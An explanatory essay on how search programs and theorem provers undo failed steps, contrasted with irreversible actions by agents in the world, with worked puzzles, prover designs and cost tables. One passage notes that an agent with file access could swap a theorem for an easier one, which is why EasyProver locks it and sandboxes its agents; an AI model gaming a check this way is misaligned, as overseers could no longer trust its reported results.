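# Free backtracking in proof search and irreversible action in the physical world

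## What does it mean for a search to undo a step?

Backtracking is a search method in which a program builds a candidate solution one step at a time. When the program finds that its steps so far cannot lead to a solution, it returns to an earlier point and tries a different step. Puzzle solvers and many programs that look for mathematical proofs work this way. A failed attempt wastes only computing time. An agent that acts in the world, whether a person, a robot or software with access to a bank account, often cannot undo a step.

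The difference matters in the debate over the dangers of advanced AI. People who doubt that capable AI must be dangerous cite theorem provers, which are powerful programs that search for proofs on a vast scale yet endanger nobody. Critics answer that a prover works where it can erase every mistake, so its record is poor evidence about a system whose mistakes would persist. The strength of that answer depends on what exactly a search erases when it goes back a step.

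### States, actions and a very small puzzle

A *state* is a description of a situation. An *action* turns one state into another, and a *goal* is a test that a state passes or fails. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *State Spaces*, require a state to contain everything needed to predict what an action will do and to tell whether it satisfies the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that passes the test.

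A *search tree* records the sequences of actions a program has considered. The root represents the starting state, each branch represents an action, and each node represents the state that results. *Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of study notes, explains that the same state can appear at several nodes, but every node has exactly one path back to the root. A program follows that path when it backtracks.

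Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Classical Planning*, describe a puzzle small enough to search by hand. A car has a flat tire on its axle and a good spare in the trunk, and the goal is to have the spare on the axle. The available actions are taking the spare out of the trunk, taking the flat off the axle, putting a tire from the ground onto the axle once the flat is off, and leaving the car overnight. The car is in a bad neighborhood, so if it is left overnight, both tires will be gone.

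Suppose that a program tries these actions in an unlucky order:

1. From the start, it leaves the car overnight. In the resulting state there are no tires to remove or mount, and another night changes nothing. This is a *dead end*, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal.
2. The program backtracks to the start and takes the flat off the axle. It then tries the overnight action again, meets the same dead end, and goes back one step, to the state with the flat on the ground and the spare in the trunk.
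3. From there it takes out the spare.
4. It puts the spare on the axle, and the state passes the goal test.

The program has lost the tires twice and still found a perfect three-step plan, even though no action in the puzzle brings back a stolen tire. It recovered because it had kept its description of the earlier state and could return to it. Whether a search can backtrack over an action therefore does not depend on whether anyone could reverse that action in the physical world.

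The puzzle also shows that an irreversible action doesn't always lead to a dead end. Someone who takes the flat off the axle can put it back, but taking the spare out of the trunk is irreversible because the rules include no action that puts a tire into the trunk. Removing the spare is still harmless, since every solution requires it. Leaving the car overnight is also irreversible, and it makes the task impossible.

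### Conclusions and effects

In the puzzle, the program discarded a set of conclusions about a car. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make the same division for software agents built on language models, splitting an agent's state into two layers. The *epistemic state* is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. The agent can always roll this back by cutting off the later part of its context. The *world state* consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, and it can roll back only some of those. They point out that a better planner still cannot unsend an email that has arrived.

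A chess program can undo a step in its search but not a move on the board. While choosing a move, it can examine a line, see that it loses a rook, and drop it. Once it plays a move, the position changes. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by Rich, Knight and Nair, describes a chess program that notices a blunder a couple of moves too late. The program cannot ignore the blunder or restart the game from the earlier position, so it has to make the best of the current one. The rules of chess are the same in both cases; the only difference is that the program has played the move instead of just considering it.

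Retrying after a failure can look like backtracking but not be quite the same. In *Acting with Hierarchical Refinement*, Nau (2025) describes a controller with two robots and a container to fetch from an unknown place. The controller sends the first robot to look in one location, but the robot's sensor fails. The controller marks that method as tried, returns to its list of candidates and sends the second robot. Nau polls his students on whether this is the same as a backtracking search. It is the same in the controller's bookkeeping, since the program has returned to an earlier choice and picked another option. But the first robot is now at the new location with a broken sensor, and the second attempt starts from the world as the first attempt left it.

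Trying again from the same starting point requires a *reset*, which puts the environment back exactly as it was. Developers can reset a simulator or a video game by loading a saved state, but nobody can reset the street where the car lost its tires. The owner can make the car drivable again by buying new tires, but will then have less money than before.

### Searching in a model and searching in the world

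An agent needs a *world model*, an internal way to predict the effects of its actions, to find out where an action leads without taking it. In the tire puzzle, the model is the list of actions with their conditions and effects. *Offline search* takes place entirely in such a model, before the agent acts. Poole and Mackworth, in *Problem Solving as Search*, call it computation inside the agent and contrast it with a robot lifting cushions to look for keys.

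Offline search lets an agent treat an irreversible problem as reversible while it is planning. Rich and colleagues note that this requires the agent to be able to predict the results of its steps. In the 8-puzzle, a tray of eight sliding tiles with one empty space, every move has a known result, so a program can plan the whole sequence and never slide a real tile the wrong way. In bridge, the player cannot see the other hands, so a complete plan may be impossible.

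In Poole and Mackworth's account, the standard theory of search assumes that the agent knows all the possible states, knows which one it is in, has actions with known and certain effects, and can recognize the goal. Their example of a delivery robot shows what a model can leave out. The robot can pick up parcels and put them down, and in the model, putting one down and picking it up again restores the earlier state. The model omits the battery and whether a parcel is fragile. If the robot breaks a vase while putting it down, picking it up again restores the earlier state in the model but doesn't repair the vase, so an agent can be wrong about which of its steps it can undo.

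An agent without an adequate model has to use *online search*. It acts, observes the result and then chooses again, learning what an action does only by taking it. The usual example is a robot that has to map an unfamiliar building. If it turns into a blind corridor, it can backtrack only by driving back, which takes time and power. Sometimes it may not be able to drive back at all. In Poole and Mackworth's delivery domain, each door opens in one direction only, so a robot that has pushed through one must find another way round. A planner working from a floor plan would abandon the same route without moving the robot.

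The division between offline and online is less sharp in practice, because an agent with a good model may still lack the time to use it. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) deals with systems such as autonomous vehicles, whose planner has to return the next action within a fixed limit of seconds or less. It searches some way ahead, commits to a step, and searches again. If the goal is reachable from every state, a bad step only makes the route longer. But a step into a dead end makes the goal unreachable, and this can happen well before any visible harm. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2018) gives the example of a robot already moving too fast toward an obstacle to avoid the crash.

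Simulators can partly make up for an agent's ignorance, since the agent can experiment in them and act more carefully in the real world. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, recommend this combination because simulated exploration is cheaper and safer. They also warn that simulated outcomes may not match real ones, which is the fragile parcel problem on a larger scale.

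### Degrees of reversibility

Many steps fall between those that take no effort to undo and those that nobody can undo. Rich and colleagues sort problems into three classes. Theorem proving is *ignorable*: a lemma that turns out to be useless is still true, so the prover can leave it in place. The 8-puzzle is *recoverable*, because the player can slide a tile back, though this takes an extra move and a record of the order of the moves. Chess is *irrecoverable*. Zhai and colleagues classify single actions instead of whole problems, and they add a class for effects that an agent can compensate for without reversing them. Together the two schemes give four degrees of reversibility.

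| Degree | What it takes to undo the step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing, since the step changed nothing outside the agent | A useless lemma; reading a file |
| Costly | An action that restores the earlier state exactly | Sliding a tile back; deleting a file the agent has just created |
| Partial | A remedy that leaves an acceptable state, different from the earlier one | Sending a correction after a mistaken email; canceling a ticket for a fee |
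| Impossible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

The boundaries depend on circumstances and judgment. A deleted file is easy to restore if there is a backup but is otherwise lost, although the command is the same. A correction is enough to fix an email with the wrong meeting time, but it does little for an email that reveals a secret. Whether undoing an action is prohibitive also depends on the resources of whoever has to undo it. In ordinary use, an *irreversible action* is one that is either impossible to undo or too difficult or expensive to undo in practice.

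Returning to an earlier position does not restore the resources used along the way. In a video game that Poole and Mackworth describe, each step on a grid uses one unit of fuel, and a player with an empty tank cannot move. A step to the right followed by a step to the left brings the player back to the same square with two fewer units. Far from the fuel station, those two moves could leave the player stuck and unable to finish the game. Time is also used up, and unlike fuel, it cannot be replenished. Zhai and colleagues leave elapsed time out of their agent's state because they consider it a sunk cost with no bearing on how far to roll back. That is reasonable for an agent booking a trip with days to spare, but for a vehicle approaching an obstacle, lost time is most of the problem.

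It is tempting to summarize a task by a single number. Zhai and colleagues define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of a task's available tools whose actions either leave the world unchanged or have an exact inverse:

ρ = (harmless or exactly reversible tools) / (all available tools)

They infer that, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n of the actions in a run of n would be costly or impossible to undo if the user changed the instructions. This holds only if the agent uses the tools whose effects are hard to undo at least in proportion to their number. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the stakes. An agent with nine read-only tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether its payments are small or large enough to empty a pension fund.

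### Three ideas to keep apart

The critics' answer about theorem provers can mean several things, because a prover has more than one advantage over an agent in the world.

One advantage of a prover is that it can reverse its steps. Lacking this advantage need not be dangerous. People make irreversible payments every day, and most of them come to no harm. The danger depends on which irreversible actions are available and whether the agent can recognize the bad ones beforehand.

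A prover can also learn by trying steps, without risk. The risk of learning by trying depends as much on ignorance as on irreversibility. A driver who doesn't know that tires get stolen in a neighborhood may find out only by leaving the car there overnight and losing them, while a driver who knows will park elsewhere. Chess moves can't be taken back, but a player knows exactly what each move does to the board, so finding out carries no risk.

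The number of attempts also matters, separately from whether moves can be undone. A chess player who loses a game can usually start another, and so can learn from a long series of irreversible mistakes. Someone who must solve an 8-puzzle in a single timed sitting can reverse every move but still has only one attempt.

A system in the world may lack any one of these advantages and still have the others. Some writers argue that humanity will get only one chance to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) without disaster. Because that claim is about the number of attempts, it needs more support than the fact that some actions are irreversible.

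## How do theorem provers abandon failed lines, and what does it cost?

Many current theorem provers work in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. They save the positions they reach and keep choosing which one to work on next. They seldom go back one step at a time, as the program in the tire puzzle did. Instead, they often abandon a line by giving it a smaller and smaller share of the search.

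### A short proof with two failures

*Running Lean at Scale*, an article by Harmonic, the company that built the prover Aristotle, uses as its example the small theorem that if an integer x is 2 or −2, then x × x = 4. A person or program writes the proof as a series of *tactics*, commands that each carry out one logical step. The *proof state* between two tactics consists of the goals still to be proved and the facts available for proving them. This proof starts with one goal, x × x = 4, and one useful fact, named h, which states that x = 2 or x = −2.

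Suppose that a prover makes two bad choices while looking for this proof:

1. It tries `rfl`, which proves an equation if both sides compute to the same value. Lean can't compute x × x without knowing x, so it returns an error, and the proof state stays as it was.
2. It tries `clear h`, which deletes the fact h. Lean accepts this. The goal is now to prove x × x = 4 with no information about x, which is impossible because the equation is false for most integers.
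3. The prover returns to the state it saved before deleting h. It tries `rcases h with ha | hb`, which splits h into its two cases. Lean replaces the single goal with two: one where x = 2 and one where x = −2.
4. In the first case, `rw [ha]` replaces x with 2. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4, which `rfl` proves.
5. The prover deals with −2 in the same way. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

Lean reported the first mistake at once. It accepted the second because deleting an assumption is a legal step, so the prover had to discover that the goal could no longer be proved. Neither mistake appears in the finished proof, which contains only the tactics that worked.

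### How Aristotle chooses where to search

Aristotle earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The system uses a large language model to propose tactics, Lean to carry them out, and the same model to estimate how promising each resulting state is (Harmonic Team, 2025, *Aristotle*).

Lean's states are *memoryless*, meaning that what a tactic does depends on the current state and not on how the search got there. Aristotle therefore treats two states as one if they have the same goals, facts and variable names. Lines that take the same steps in a different order can meet at a single node, which turns the search tree into a graph, and work done at that node counts for all of them. One small exception is the tactic `aesop`, which uses information from outside the proof state and so can behave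 differently in two states that look identical. The team had to work around this. They also show the model the tactics that led to each state. In theory this history is irrelevant, but they found that it kept the search from going in circles.

To choose a tactic, Aristotle uses a variant of PUCT (Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees), a rule known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The usual form of PUCT gives each tactic *a* in a state *s* a score, and the search picks the tactic with the highest one:

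score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of visits so far to tactic a in state s. P(s, a) is the probability that the model gave the tactic in advance. N(s, a) counts visits to the tactic, N(s) counts visits to all tactics in that state, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favors tactics that have done well, and the second favors tactics that the model rated as probable but the search has rarely visited.

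For example, suppose that the model gives one tactic a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, that c is 1, and that an untried tactic has a Q of 0. Every visit to the first tactic returns a value of 0.1. After four visits it still leads, by 0.42 to 0.40. After five it trails, by 0.40 to 0.45, and the search turns to the second tactic. The prover will come back to the first if the second does badly too.

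A tactic such as `rcases` complicates the choice because it produces several goals, and the proof needs all of them. A state needs only one tactic that works. Computer scientists call this combination an *AND/OR* structure. Once Aristotle has picked the most promising tactic, it works first on the goal that looks hardest, because time spent on an easy goal is wasted if another goal is impossible.

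*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier prover that handles this differently. Its search descends into all of a tactic's goals at once and multiplies their estimated chances of success, so goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 give the tactic a value of 0.09. Multiplying is correct only if the goals are independent, but two goals can share a placeholder for a value that the proof has yet to fix, and filling it in for one goal also settles it for the other. Aristotle keeps such goals together in one state.

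Aristotle can also try to disprove a goal, by adding the logical negation of each single goal to the search as something else to prove. In the example, once the prover has deleted h, the negation is that x × x is not 4 for some integer x, and x = 1 proves it. The prover can then drop that state for good. This refutes only the state that followed from deleting h, not the original theorem. Aristotle also found four false exercises in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample to each.

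### Three conditions for a harmless return

Backtracking after a failure does no harm in Lean because a program can copy the proof state exactly, the rules are known, and a checker verifies the result immediately.

Harmonic's software relies heavily on copying Lean states. It can export a state as data and load it into another Lean process, so many machines can explore different branches from the same starting point. During the 2025 olympiad, the company ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors at once. It rents the cheapest kind of cloud machine, which the provider can take back before the work is finished. When a machine is lost mid-step, the system sends the same request to another one.

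Lean's rules are fixed and fully written down, so a prover can run a tactic and check the result rather than having to predict it. The finished proof is made of the same steps the prover tried during the search, which avoids the mismatch that can arise between a robot's simulator and the real world.

The Lean checker is also fast, processing a request in about 0.2 seconds once it has loaded its libraries, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Checking helped Aristotle with the fourth olympiad problem. Its informal argument confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. While translating the argument into Lean, Aristotle repaired the error and kept the main idea. Without a checker, a program could build on such a mistake for a long time, and once it detected a problem, it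 might not be able to determine how far back to go.

The checker tests whether a step is legal and whether any goals remain, but not whether the step was wise, as the `clear h` example showed. Ganguly and colleagues note that the harm from breaking a problem up badly may become visible only many steps later. A prover can therefore spend a long time in a dead end, although it can always back out, which not every agent in the physical world can do.

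### What failed lines cost

The number of possible lines grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If a prover considers six tactics at every state, there are about 60 million sequences of ten tactics. At 0.2 seconds per sequence, one processor would need 140 days to try them all. For sequences of twenty tactics, even 500,000 processors would need about 46 years. Exhaustive search is impractical even with free backtracking, so provers depend on good guesses about where to look.

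AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, shows how much computation the remaining failures use. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 olympiad. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computation. The paper's supplementary data give the share of a collection of olympiad problems in Lean that AlphaProof solved at each of four compute budgets. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for one day.

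| Budget per problem | Multiple of the smallest budget | Method | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 1 | Tree search | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 360 | Tree search | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days | 36,000 | Search with retraining | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days | 360,000 | Search with retraining | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

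With 360,000 times the computation, AlphaProof raised the share of problems it solved from 44.8% to 72.6% in algebra and from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics. Some of that gain came from training, because at the two larger budgets AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on them. With tree search alone, 360 times the computation added about 8 percentage points in algebra, 2 in combinatorics and 23 in number theory. About four in five combinatorics problems remained unsolved at the largest budget, even though the program could back out of every failed line without harm.

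In the main phase of training, AlphaProof also used more computation on a problem after each failed attempt. It started with 250 simulations, each a single pass through the search, and multiplied the number by 1.17 after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000. A problem would reach the limit after 27 failures.

Provers have become much cheaper since then. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, tested their prover on 80 of the harder problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. With a limit of $3 per problem, it solved 96.3% of them at an average cost of $0.95. An agent that used the same language model in one long conversation solved 80.0% at an average cost of $1.44.

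LEVER ignores money already spent when it decides whether to abandon a line. It estimates the cost of finishing the proof from each open goal. The estimate for a tactic or other decomposition is the sum of the estimates for all the goals it creates, and the estimate for a goal is that of its cheapest option. Each failed attempt at a goal raises its estimate. Because the estimates are noisy, LEVER restarts a goal it has already broken down only if a new attempt looks cheaper by a clear margin. A sound line can therefore be worth dropping because another looks cheaper to finish.

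### How failures guide later search

A prover that backtracked without recording why a line failed would keep making the same mistake. SAT solvers, which are programs that solve *satisfiability* problems, have a particularly clean way to avoid this. Given a list of yes-or-no choices and a list of constraints, a SAT solver looks for a set of choices that meets every constraint.

Suppose a solver is planning a meeting. It chooses to hold the meeting on Monday, then to serve lunch, then to print the agenda, and then to use the small room. One constraint requires a projector for a Monday meeting in the small room, and another forbids one, so the plan contradicts itself. A simple backtracking program would change its latest choice, the room. If the large room also failed, for some other reason, the program would reverse its choice about the agenda, then try the small room again and reach the same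 contradiction. Lunch and the agenda have no bearing on that contradiction, but the program could reach it once for each combination of the two, or four times in all. With 20 irrelevant yes-or-no choices, it could do so more than a million times.

A solver with *clause learning* works out which choices caused the contradiction. It adds a constraint, or clause, saying that the meeting cannot be both on Monday and in the small room. It then jumps back to the choice of Monday, without trying other options for lunch or the agenda, and rules out the small room. The new clause follows logically from the original constraints, so it cannot exclude a solution, and it holds in every other branch of the search. Solvers often delete some learned clauses to save memory, which is also safe because they can derive them again.

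When a batch of attempts leaves a problem unsolved, Aristotle can retrain its model on records of those attempts before trying again. The Harmonic Team found that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same amount of search. The failed attempts therefore have a lasting effect on the prover, but the theorem it returns to is unchanged.

Aristotle's model learns to estimate a state's promise from states that the search has proved, and from nearby states that it has disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. A goal that the search failed to prove may still be true. Treating it as a negative example is usually useful, but could teach the model to avoid a line that would have worked with more time.

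Aristotle also keeps what it proved during a failed attempt. Before tackling a hard theorem, it lists *lemmas*, smaller results that should lead to the main one. If the attempt fails, it marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the language model for a revised list that keeps the proved ones. It also instructs the model to consider whether the strategy was unworkable, or was sound but the lemmas were too far apart.

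### Discarding the only solution

In most of the methods described so far, the search can return to a line it abandoned. Keeping every line open takes a lot of computing resources, so many programs delete the ones that look worst.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, illustrate the danger with the 24 game, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. The numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a language model scores three possible first moves:

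- Adding 4 and 8 leaves 7, 8 and 12, with a score of 82.
- Dividing 8 by 4 leaves 2, 7 and 8, with a score of 80.
- Dividing 8 by 8 leaves 1, 4 and 7, with a score of 76.

A program that keeps only the top two moves deletes the third, which is the only one that can reach 24, since 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. It will then find no solution, however well it searches the other two branches.

Averaging more scores from the model doesn't solve the problem if the model consistently ranks the wrong move too high. Qian and colleagues measured this on a route-planning task with 50 stops, averaging 16 scores for each option at the points where the model's ranking conflicted with the best route. Keeping only the top four options still discarded the best one at 64.4% of those points, and keeping the top six discarded it at 39.1%.

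They also worked out when deletion is safe. If the model's scores can be off by a constant error of up to L, their guarantee covers an option only if its true value is more than 4L below the best option's. With an error of up to 3 points, the gap must exceed 12 points, however many scores the program averages.

PAC-CF, their method, deletes an option only if it trails the leader by more than a fixed margin, which they set using practice tasks with known solutions. In the 24 game, any margin of at least 6 points would keep the third move. This caution limits the savings, which averaged 9.5% of requests with a budget of 500 requests per task. The guarantee applies to searches that run without the deletions, but deleting a branch can change which options appear later.

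A prover can abandon a goal that has a proof. Lample and colleagues' program marked a goal as invalid when every tactic the model had suggested for it failed, and then removed the tactics that led to that goal. The model suggested only some of the unlimited number of possible tactics, so an invalid goal might still have had a proof. Aristotle reduces this risk by requesting more tactics as it returns to a state. When it has proved the negation of a goal, it can safely delete the goal.

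A bad deletion is irreversible only within a single run. Someone can restart the search from the same starting position with a wider selection, losing only the computation already used. So even after a search discards its only solution, recovery is easier than it is for the driver whose tires are gone.

### Provers that use a computer

Many of the strongest provers are now general-purpose language models that work as agents. Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver on Anthropic's Fable 5 with no additional training. It proved 669 of the 672 Putnam problems in PutnamBench and all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. It also proved 52.7% of a harder set of statements about computer programs, with half an hour for each.

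An agent in EasyProver can edit files, run commands in a sandboxed shell (a command line isolated from the rest of the computer), inspect Lean's proof states and try several tactics at once. It can also launch other agents to pursue different strategies, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 of them. Each new agent gets its own copy of the project and reports back only what it found. The parent agent reads the reports and decides which lines to continue. Aristotle makes that choice partly by counting visits. Little of the failed work reaches the agent. In one example, testing tactics produced about 30,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), but the agent received only the successful tactic, which was about 30 tokens long.

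Agents of this kind also abandon ideas that nobody has yet written in Lean. In August 2026, Anthropic described its model Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 agents that ran 2,400 shell commands between them. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised from 41.6% to 67.2% the share of the Riemann zeta function's relevant zeros that are proven to lie where the hypothesis predicts.

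The agents had ways to recognize a bad idea early. In Anthropic's account of a session on the hypothesis, each agent's instructions listed earlier reports to read first and required it to test its idea on a similar case in which the hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that works equally well there must contain an error. A failed idea could also be useful elsewhere. In Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an agent found nothing useful in its assigned approach, then applied the same mathematical object to a different one.

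Also in August, Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in about 11 days, using 29,511 smaller theorems. On the third day, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent pointed out a false assumption in another's plan. The second agent checked the objection and abandoned its approach, but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before working on its proof, which caught several false ones early.

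On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

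A failed proof attempt may not be harmless if the prover can run shell commands, because returning to an earlier proof state doesn't undo their effects. EasyProver makes failures harmless by running its agents in a sandbox, giving each one a private copy of the files, and reversing any change to the final solution that fails its checks. It also locks the theorem statement, because an agent that can edit files could replace it with an easier one.

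Even checking a proof can run someone else's code on the reader's machine, because Lean files can contain executable code. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contained no such code, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with the result.

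## What changes when a step cannot be taken back?

A prover that has worked for days on a false lemma can still return to the theorem it started with. In Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from about 1980, a single move can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The player walks around a small maze and must push every box onto a marked target. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) explains that the player can push only one box at a time and can never pull one.

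To push a box, the player has to stand on the opposite side of it. A box in a corner has walls on two sides, so the player has nowhere to stand to push it out, and it stays there for the rest of the game. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) adds a less obvious case, a box against a wall. The player may still be able to push it along the wall, but has lost if it cannot reach a target that way. The order of the pushes also matters, since a box that is harmless in itself can block the way to another.

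A Sokoban solver can push a box into a corner in its model, detect that the puzzle can no longer be solved, and return to a saved position. A person who makes the same push in a version without an undo button has lost, even though the game still accepts moves. *PACE* (2026) points out that when a program commits to several moves at once, one bad batch can make a Sokoban puzzle permanently unsolvable.

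A box stuck in a corner is easy to spot, but other lost positions are harder to recognize. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* cites a proof by Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that deciding whether a position is solvable is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No fast general method is known, so a player may keep playing long after making the puzzle unsolvable.

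### Dead ends and safe exploration

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach a goal. A state space is *safely explorable* if the agent can never enter a dead end. Sokoban is not safely explorable, because a player can get into a position that can't be solved. The 8-puzzle is, because the solution is never more than 31 moves away, however badly someone has played.

A town with one-way streets is still safely explorable if a driver who takes a wrong turn can always reach the destination by another route. Whether a place is safely explorable also depends on the goal. A robot that rolls down a ramp it cannot climb has reached a dead end if its charger is at the top, but not if the charger is at the bottom.

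### Why no algorithm avoids every dead end

Suppose a robot has to find the exit of an unfamiliar building. It comes to two identical doors, each of which locks behind anyone who goes through. One leads to the exit and the other to a sealed room. The robot sees the same thing whichever door leads to the exit, so its program must choose the same door in both cases, and in one of them that door leads to the sealed room. Weinman's *Online Search* takes this reasoning from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which concludes that no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces.

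Computer scientists call this an *adversary argument*, because it works as if an opponent built the rest of the environment after seeing the program's choice. If the robot tosses a coin instead, it escapes half the time, but its chance of getting through 20 such pairs of doors in a row is less than one in a million.

The argument concerns guarantees, not how common such doors are. It also fails if the robot has any reliable clue, such as a draft under one door or a floor plan. To avoid dead ends, an agent needs knowledge of its particular environment, which a cleverer general method cannot replace. Learning algorithms have the same problem when some mistakes are permanent.

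A complete model isn't always enough either. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-time Heuristic Search* gives a version of the argument for an agent that knows all the rules but has limited time. Suppose the agent can examine k states before it has to move. The adversary builds a fork with two paths that look identical for k + 1 states, then puts the goal at the end of whichever path the agent doesn't choose. The agent's model contains the information it needs, but it has to move before it can search far enough to find it.

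### Measuring the cost of ignorance

The *competitive ratio* is the cost of an agent's actions divided by the lowest possible cost if it had known the environment in advance. University slides from NUS, *Informed search algorithms*, give the example of an agent that travels a distance of 30 when the best route was 20, for a ratio of 1.5.

If the doors in the building don't lock, a wrong choice adds only a limited distance. Suppose each door opens onto a corridor 20 meters long. A robot that tries the wrong one first walks 20 meters in, 20 meters back and 20 meters to the exit, so the ratio of its path to the shortest route is 3. If the doors lock behind the robot, a wrong choice means it never reaches the exit, and the ratio has no finite value. The ratio can also be unbounded when the wrong door does lead to the exit, because the adversary can make the detour arbitrarily long compared with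 the best route.

The ratio can be unbounded even when a robot is able to turn back. *Multidimensional online robot motion* considers a spherical robot that must find its way through an unknown space by touch. In three or more dimensions, any algorithm can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible route. The problem becomes manageable if the robot can assume a fixed minimum clearance around it, which is again knowledge about the environment.

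An agent can do badly because it doesn't know what is coming or because it can't revise its choices. Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues (2017) separated these two causes in *Relaxing the Irrevocability Requirement for Online Graph Algorithms*. In the problems they studied, requests arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must accept or reject each without knowing what will follow.

One of the problems is like that of a venue that receives booking requests, some of which clash, and wants to accept as many as it can. If every decision is final, an adversary can wait until the venue accepts a booking and then send only requests that clash with it but not with each other. Out of 100 requests, the venue ends up with one booking when it could have had 99. The table gives the worst-case ratio between the best possible number of bookings and the number the venue gets.

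| What the venue can revise | Worst-case ratio for n requests | With 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n − 1 | 99 |
| It can cancel bookings | n/2, rounded up | 50 |
| It can accept earlier requests late | Grows in proportion to n | No exact figure, but at most 99 |
| Both, but cancellations are final | About 2.6 | About 2.6 |

With both freedoms, the venue can follow a simple rule of replacing some of its bookings whenever it can put in at least √3 (about 1.7) times as many. It still cannot see the future, so the best possible schedule may hold up to 2.6 times as many bookings as its own. The rest of the gap, which grows without limit as requests arrive, comes from having to stand by its decisions.

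These are worst cases, and a real venue rarely faces an adversary. The value of revision also varies by problem. In a problem about pairing people up, both freedoms together improved the ratio only from 2 to 1.5, but in one about building the cheapest network, permission to drop a link later was enough to reach the best possible result.

### Undo is worth most when errors show early

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If one wrong step ruins the result and the agent can't undo it, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

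Now suppose the agent notices each error at once and can undo it. Each step takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the 20-step task takes 20/0.9, or about 22 tries, and the agent always succeeds in the end. If undoing an error takes an action of its own, the average rises to about 24 actions.

Suppose instead that errors show only at the end, when the agent can restart the task. Each attempt takes 20 steps and succeeds 12% of the time, so the agent needs about 8.2 attempts on average, or 165 steps. Being able to take back a single step would help little, because the agent wouldn't know which step to take back.

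Other arrangements fall between these two. The agent might check its work after every fifth step and return to the last check if it finds an error. Or it might notice errors at once but be able to correct them only by starting again. The table gives the average number of steps to success for this task and for one five times as long.

| Arrangement | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without undo | 12% chance of success | 0.003% chance of success |
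| Notices each error at once and undoes it | 22 steps | 111 steps |
| Checks every five steps and returns to the last check | 34 steps | 169 steps |
| Notices each error at once but has to restart | 72 steps | 376,000 steps |
| Notices errors only at the end and restarts | 165 steps | 3.8 million steps |

The amount of work grows in proportion to the length of the task with undo or regular checks, but exponentially with restarts alone. Undo therefore helps most when the agent notices errors early, and it matters more as tasks get longer. A prover using Lean falls somewhere in the middle of this table, because Lean rejects an illegal step at once but accepts a legal step that is unwise.

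An agent that can't undo its steps can compensate by being more accurate. To finish the 20-step task 90% of the time in a single attempt, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means making about one-twentieth as many errors.

### How far repeated attempts help

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

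1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has the 12% chance of success from the 20-step task, 10 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success, and 18 attempts give 90%. The agent also needs a way to tell which attempt worked, as a prover does with its checker.

The formula fails if the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose the agent's 12% average comes from two kinds of task in equal numbers, one that it completes 24% of the time and one that it can never complete because its model leaves out something essential. Ten attempts at a random task then give a 47% chance of success instead of 73%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds at 12% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so repeating an attempt doesn't help.

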